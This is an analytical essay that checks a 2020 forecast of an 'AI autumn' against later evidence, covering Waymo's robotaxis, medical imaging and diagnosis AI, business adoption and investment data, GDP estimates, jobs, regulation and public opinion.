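Brooks's objection about remote overseers is now easier to check. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses data from the state regulator for the third quarter of 2026. Waymo's remote staff helped a stopped car 161,824 times, which is about four times per 100 rides, once every 206 miles, or 1,760 times a day. If each took ten minutes, the work would fill about 37 eight-hour shifts a day, for a service that gave more than 44,000 daily rides. The data do not show how many people watch cars without being asked for help, but this workload is far below one overseer per car.

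The rate of these stops per mile did not fall between the second and third quarters, so Waymo has not yet shown that its cars' need for help is declining.

Brooks had published dated forecasts in January 2018 and reviewed them every year. Most took the form "no earlier than", so they could prove too pessimistic only if the technology arrived before the date he gave. In his 2021 review he still thought none of his car forecasts had been too pessimistic. He had forecast driverless taxis in ten big American cities no earlier than 2025, which was about right. But he had also said that before 2032 no driverless service in a major city would let people choose any pick-up and drop-off point, even within a limited area. According to Waymo, by July 2026 its customers in more than ten cities could hail a car at any hour and go where they wanted within its service area.

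He could reply that his definition ruled out people operating the car remotely. Waymo says its remote staff advise the car and do not steer it. If that is accurate, his forecast was too pessimistic by at least six years. His complaint that such a service had to make money has held up better. Hong reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05bn on revenue of $372m in the third quarter of 2026. Hubbard found that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carried no passenger.

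### Whether learning or engineering solved the problem

Waymo's cars use deep learning to recognise objects and predict what they will do, so its success is partly due to the methods that Cross doubted. But its engineers also worked around the limits of those methods. The cars carry radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, as well as cameras, and they compare what they sense with a detailed map that Waymo made beforehand.

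These additions make brittleness less dangerous. A car whose map already shows a stop sign does not have to rely on reading it. *Road block* mentions an image-recognition program that mistook a motorbike at an odd angle for a parachute. If a car made the same mistake, its lidar would still detect something solid in the way. If the car cannot decide what to do, it can stop and ask a person. None of this requires the general reasoning that Cummings thought was missing.

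Brooks and Cummings therefore seem to have identified a real weakness but misjudged its consequences. They assumed that a car would need something like human judgement before it could drive safely among people, but in mapped cities it needed enough data, overlapping sensors and a way to stop safely when it could not handle a situation.

Cummings's claim still holds if "full self-driving" means what engineers call level 5, a car that can drive itself anywhere it is legal to drive. Waymo's cars are level 4, which means they need no driver but work only under certain conditions. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's safety record comes entirely from urban roads it had mapped in advance. But Waymo's service in 15 cities goes far beyond the airport shuttles Cummings thought realistic, and it refutes Cross's suggestion that self-driving cars might never arrive.

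Tesla and the British company Wayve are testing whether self-driving cars can rely more on learning and less on hand-built structure, by training networks to go from sensor data to driving decisions. Paxton (2026), in *Cybercab Scale-up*, thinks this could let Tesla expand to new cities faster than Waymo, and notes that Wayve once drove through 90 cities in 90 days. Tesla's million miles are too few to show whether the approach works. Human drivers in Waymo's cities would have only about four injury crashes in that distance, so a good or bad result could easily be luck.

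### Scans, radiologists and diagnosis

Medical AI had a similar weakness. In 2018 researchers at Mount Sinai, a hospital network in New York, found that a system trained to detect pneumonia on chest x-rays did worse on x-rays from hospitals not included in its training data. It had learned to recognise where a scan came from, partly from the small metal tokens that radiographers place in the corner of the image.

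This helped because, in the study by John Zech and colleagues, about 34% of Mount Sinai's scans showed pneumonia, against about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. Given two random scans from the combined set, one with pneumonia and one without, a program that always chose Mount Sinai's over the other institution's would pick the one with pneumonia about 86% of the time, counting ties as half. The full system scored 93% on that measure with scans from the institutions it had trained on, but only 82% at a third hospital. A developer who tested it only on scans from the training institutions would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

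Cross contrasted such difficulties with a 2016 remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning. Hinton said it was obvious that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years or perhaps ten, both of which have now passed.

Radiologists have prospered. In a 2025 article for the magazine Works in Progress, Deena Mousa reported that American training programmes in diagnostic radiology offered a record 1,208 places that year. The average radiologist earned about $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology, but most do one narrow task, such as finding a stroke or a lung nodule. Radiologists spend much of their time on other work, including talking to patients and colleagues. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, and that he had been wrong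 about the timing but not the direction.

He has a point about the direction. In a Swedish trial of breast screening with more than 100,000 women, software sorted the scans by risk so that one radiologist, instead of the usual two, could read most of them. This cut the number of readings by 44%, and the radiologists found more cancers. Cross was right that AI would not soon make radiologists obsolete, but the number of radiologists is a poor measure of what the software can do.

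Diagnosis is a harder test of reasoning than reading a scan, because a doctor must decide what to ask and which tests to order. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a study that Microsoft published in Science on 22 October 2026, comparing its system, MAI-DxO, with general physicians on this task. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (June 2025) presented an earlier Microsoft study, in which the system scored up to 85.5% and physicians, who could not look anything up, about 20%. The Science study added more typical emergency cases, on which the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. These results count heavily against Cross's view that pattern recognisers would struggle with reasoning.

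The cases were simulated, however, so the system never had to examine a frightened patient or notice that someone was leaving out an important symptom. Specialists, whom the study did not test, would normally handle the hardest cases. Mount Sinai's pneumonia system also seemed to perform well until it was used on patients from elsewhere.

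## Whether business and public enthusiasm cooled

Enthusiasm for a technology can fade even while the technology improves, so the forecast of cooling enthusiasm has to be tested separately from technical progress. Cross wrote in June 2020 that the cooling had already begun. If he was right, company surveys and investment records from the next two or three years should show it.

### The signs Cross saw

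Much of Cross's evidence came from consultants and investors. He wrote that the same firms that had predicted a huge economic effect were reporting that managers found AI hard to implement. He also cited Gartner's "hype cycle", a curve on which a "trough of disillusionment" follows the peak of excitement. Gartner's analysts place each technology on the curve by judgement, so a claim that AI is on the way down is hard to check. Investment does not always follow the curve. Gartner put generative AI, which produces text and images, in the trough in 2025, but private investment in AI more than doubled that year.

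In March 2019 MMC, a London venture-capital firm, reported finding no evidence of AI in 40% of about 2,800 European start-ups described as AI companies. Cross thought investors were starting to notice that companies were exploiting the fashion for AI. But some of the start-ups had never claimed to use AI and had been labelled AI companies by outside databases. Those that did exaggerate presumably hoped to attract money, which suggests that enthusiasm was strong in 2019.

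His point about implementation had better support. Kahn (2020), in *Why do so few businesses see financial gains from using A.I.?*, described a spring 2020 survey of 3,000 companies by Boston Consulting Group and MIT Sloan Management Review, which found that only 10% had made significant financial gains from AI. The consultants thought that 70% of the work lay in reorganising the company and only 10% in designing the algorithms. But 57% of the companies were testing or using AI, up from 44% in 2018, so disappointing returns had not yet discouraged them.

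### A plateau in use, then a fall in investment

Later surveys fit the forecast of an autumn better. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2020* (2020) reported that 50% of companies used AI, down from 58% the year before. Michael Chui, a McKinsey partner, noticed slightly less optimism and suggested that it might reflect "the passing of AI's hype phase". Only 16% of respondents said their companies had taken deep learning beyond the pilot stage.

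The fall from 58% to 50% may not be real, because McKinsey changed its question. In 2019 it asked whether companies had embedded AI in a product or process, and in 2020 whether they had adopted it in at least one business function. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2022* (2022) has a more reliable comparison, because the wording stayed the same. The share fell from 56% in 2021 to 50% in 2022. Chui now described a plateau, and thought some organisations were realising how much they would have to change to make AI work.

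Other surveys also found little growth. *Why corporate use of A.I. flatlined in 2020* (Vanian, 2021) reported that 26% of respondents to an O'Reilly Media survey had AI products that earned revenue, about the same as in 2019. But the survey had three times as many respondents as before, and the new ones may have been less advanced. In Japan, the share of firms using AI or the Internet of Things (devices connected to a network) fell from 14% in 2019 to 12% in 2020, according to the OECD's *The Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Firms*. That survey covered only firms with at least 100 employees, and it is unclear how much of the fall was in AI use. Across the European Union, AI adoption rose only from 7.65% in 2021 to 8.06% in 2023, according to Eurostat figures in the Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025).

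The pandemic explains part of this. Vanian noted that many companies had put off expensive AI projects and spent the money on urgent needs such as video-conferencing. Japanese firms kept buying technology, and the share using cloud computing rose from 58% in 2018 to 69% in 2020, but AI was apparently easier to postpone. The pandemic is a poor explanation for the 2022 fall in McKinsey's figure or for Europe's flat figures up to 2023, by which time lockdowns were over. Cross's explanation, that organisations were struggling to use AI, fits those years better.

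Investors behaved differently. The table compares McKinsey's survey with figures for private investment, such as venture capital, from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

| Year | Companies using AI (McKinsey) | Global private investment in AI (Stanford HAI) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 47% | $43.1bn |
| 2019 | 58% | $58.2bn |
| 2020 | 50% | $73.8bn |
| 2021 | 56% | $145.4bn |
| 2022 | 50% | $113.0bn |

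Private investment in AI nearly doubled in the year after Cross's forecast. American venture capitalists alone put a record $115bn into AI companies in 2021, according to figures from the data firm PitchBook that The Economist cited in June 2022.

Private investment in AI fell by 22% in 2022 and fell further in 2023, to $104.3bn. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) also recorded 12% fewer deals in 2022, and found that AI hiring in many countries had peaked around 2020. But funding for start-ups of all kinds shrank in 2022, so it is hard to blame the decline on disappointment with AI. Ray Perrault, who co-directs the index, said in IEEE Spectrum's *State of AI 2023* (2023) that his team had not established whether AI start-ups did better or worse than the rest.

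Something like an autumn did happen, but not all at once. Companies' use of AI stalled for about three years, and investment fell for two, starting about 18 months after the forecast. The closing article, in Wladawsky-Berger's paraphrase, had likened the probable downturn to the slump after the dotcom bubble, but the actual downturn was milder. The Nasdaq share index lost more than three-quarters of its value in the dotcom slump, whereas AI investment fell 28% from its peak and was still well above its 2020 level.

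### Adoption and investment since ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and business use began to grow again. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) shows that the share of American businesses paying for AI jumped after the launch and then grew steadily. In the European Union, adoption reached 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025.

Recent American figures vary enormously. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, explains why:

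- McKinsey's 2026 survey puts use at nearly nine in ten organisations, but it asks managers around the world, more than a third of them at companies with over $1bn in revenue.
- Ramp, a payments company, found that 55.9% of the American businesses in its data paid for AI in September 2026. It misses free tools, and its customers may not be typical.
- The US Census Bureau surveys a representative sample, which includes many tiny firms, and asks only about the previous two weeks.

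The official rate of AI use rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) calculated from Census Bureau data that the rate was about 41% among firms with at least 250 employees.

Much of this use is still shallow. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) notes that 64% of the American firms using AI had made no changes to their business to accommodate it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. More than two-thirds used AI regularly, but average use was only an hour and a half a week. Cross's warning that large organisations take a long time to absorb new technology still seems to be true.

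Investors have been less patient. Private investment in AI reached $344.7bn in 2025. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, had quarterly revenue of $115.8bn, double that of a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026). That quarter's revenue exceeded global private investment in AI in all of 2020. Anthropic, founded after the forecast, raised about $81bn on 19 November 2026 in the largest stock-market flotation on record, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). The shares fell below the offer price within a week, but by 4 December they were about 45% above it, according to Fortune.

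Some of the money is borrowed. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300bn of bonds in 2026, and the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026). The Bank feared that trouble in one part of the system could spread quickly to others. It also thought share prices looked stretched.

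If the boom ends in a crash, The Economist would deserve little credit for predicting it. Most investment booms end eventually, so a forecast that any later crash could confirm would have been safe to make in almost any year. Private investment would have to fall by 79% from its 2025 level just to return to its 2020 level.

The cause of a crash would also matter. Cross expected AI's abilities to disappoint people, while the Bank of England is worried about how companies are paying for it. Investors can lose fortunes even on very useful technologies, as they did with railways and fibre-optic cables. A crash would support Cross's reasoning if customers had found AI too limited to be worth buying, but his forecast would still have been more than six years early.

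### The second China

PwC's forecast that AI would add $16trn to the global economy by 2030 is a separate matter from enthusiasm, because AI could attract plenty of money and still do little for growth. Cross compared the sum with China's 2018 output of $13trn.

PwC had published the forecast in 2017 in *Sizing the Prize*, which estimated that AI could make the world's output in 2030 up to 14%, or $15.7trn, higher than it would be without AI. The figure is for that year alone. PwC expected $6.6trn to come from higher productivity and $9.1trn from consumers buying more as products improved. Spread over 13 years, a 14% gain means about one percentage point of extra growth a year. Even in 2030 nobody will be able to measure the gain directly, because there will be no world economy without AI to compare against.

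An extra percentage point of growth would be a lot. In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), summarised on the blog Conversable Economist, the Stanford economist Charles Jones points out that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Neither electricity nor computers visibly changed that rate, although an ordinary desktop now has about 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s.

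Jones argues that production is limited by its weakest links. Suppose that making a product takes one hour of desk work and one hour of physical work. If AI does the desk work instantly and for nothing, output can at most double, and only if everyone who did the desk work can switch to the physical work. If few of them can, output will rise by much less. In one of Jones's illustrative calculations, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19%. He expects changes on this scale to take decades. PwC's forecast would require the world to get about three-quarters of that gain by 2030.

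Other estimates are lower still. Daron Acemoglu of MIT calculated in 2024 that AI would add only about 1% to American GDP over ten years, although he based this on tasks that the models of the time could help with. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to raise their firms' output by 0.8% over the next three years, and nine in ten had seen no effect on productivity or employment in the previous three years. GDP misses some of the benefit because many AI tools are free. Stanford HAI puts their value to American consumers at $172bn a year, equivalent to only about 0.5% of the American economy.

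Cross will probably prove right that the forecast was implausible. But his main reason was that the technology had fundamental limits, and since 2020 it has improved far faster than output has grown.

### Paid work and jobs

The Remote Labor Index shows how fast AI is improving at paid work. It gives AI systems real freelance projects, in fields such as product design and video animation, and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025), which introduced the benchmark, reported that the best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%. The model still failed on most projects, and a freelancer also has to find clients and work out what they want. But a client who can check the work easily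 may find even a 41% success rate worth paying for.

Employment has changed much less. In the Census Bureau's survey for November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7% of answers reported no effect of AI on total employment, and the rest were split almost evenly between increases and cuts. Tabarrok considers this unusually direct evidence, but it is a little old, because the survey ended months before the best current models came out.

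Managers may also overlook people they never hired. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated that America had 1.5m fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend implied, according to Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026). They attributed the gap to workers never being hired, possibly because of AI. White-collar employment began to fall in April 2023, which seems too early for AI to be the whole explanation. The evidence is more suggestive for young programmers. Stanford HAI reports that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since 2024.

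In 2020 The Economist thought AI was creating jobs. According to Portilla's summary of the closing article, its example was Facebook's 15,000 human content moderators, twice as many as in 2017. The overall figures so far don't give much support to either that optimism or the fear of mass unemployment, but the evidence on hiring is a reason to expect larger effects.

### Political and social limits

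The closing article's main example of people restraining AI was the Dutch court ruling against SyRI, a fraud-detection system. The court objected partly because people could not find out how the system judged them. The government did not appeal. A year later it resigned over a related scandal. The tax authority, using a risk-scoring algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud.

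In the week the 2020 report appeared, IBM withdrew from general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales of the technology to American police.

The main law passed since then is the European Union's AI Act. Since February 2025 it has banned several uses like those that worried The Economist, including social scoring and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. Since August 2025 it has also imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York passed a similar one in December.

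But governments have also shown support for AI. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. That December, President Donald Trump ordered federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws. Willison recounts that an executive order of September 2026 led the Census Bureau to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its survey.

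The closing article was therefore right that democracies would impose limits. Its subtitle added that these limits would slow progress "even more", but there is little sign that they have. European businesses' use of AI more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, as the AI Act was coming into force.

Public enthusiasm cooled, though later than Cross expected. The Pew Research Center found that 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021, and 38% in 2022. The share jumped to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT had shown millions of people what AI could do. In 2025 it was 50%, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. This fits the closing article's suggestion that people might turn against AI because of its strengths, but not the opening article's expectation that enthusiasm would fade because AI had failed to deliver.

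Opinion has also shifted on whether AI could endanger humanity, a fear that Cross called overblown and attributed to "doom-mongers". In May 2023 Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many researchers still doubt that the danger is so great.
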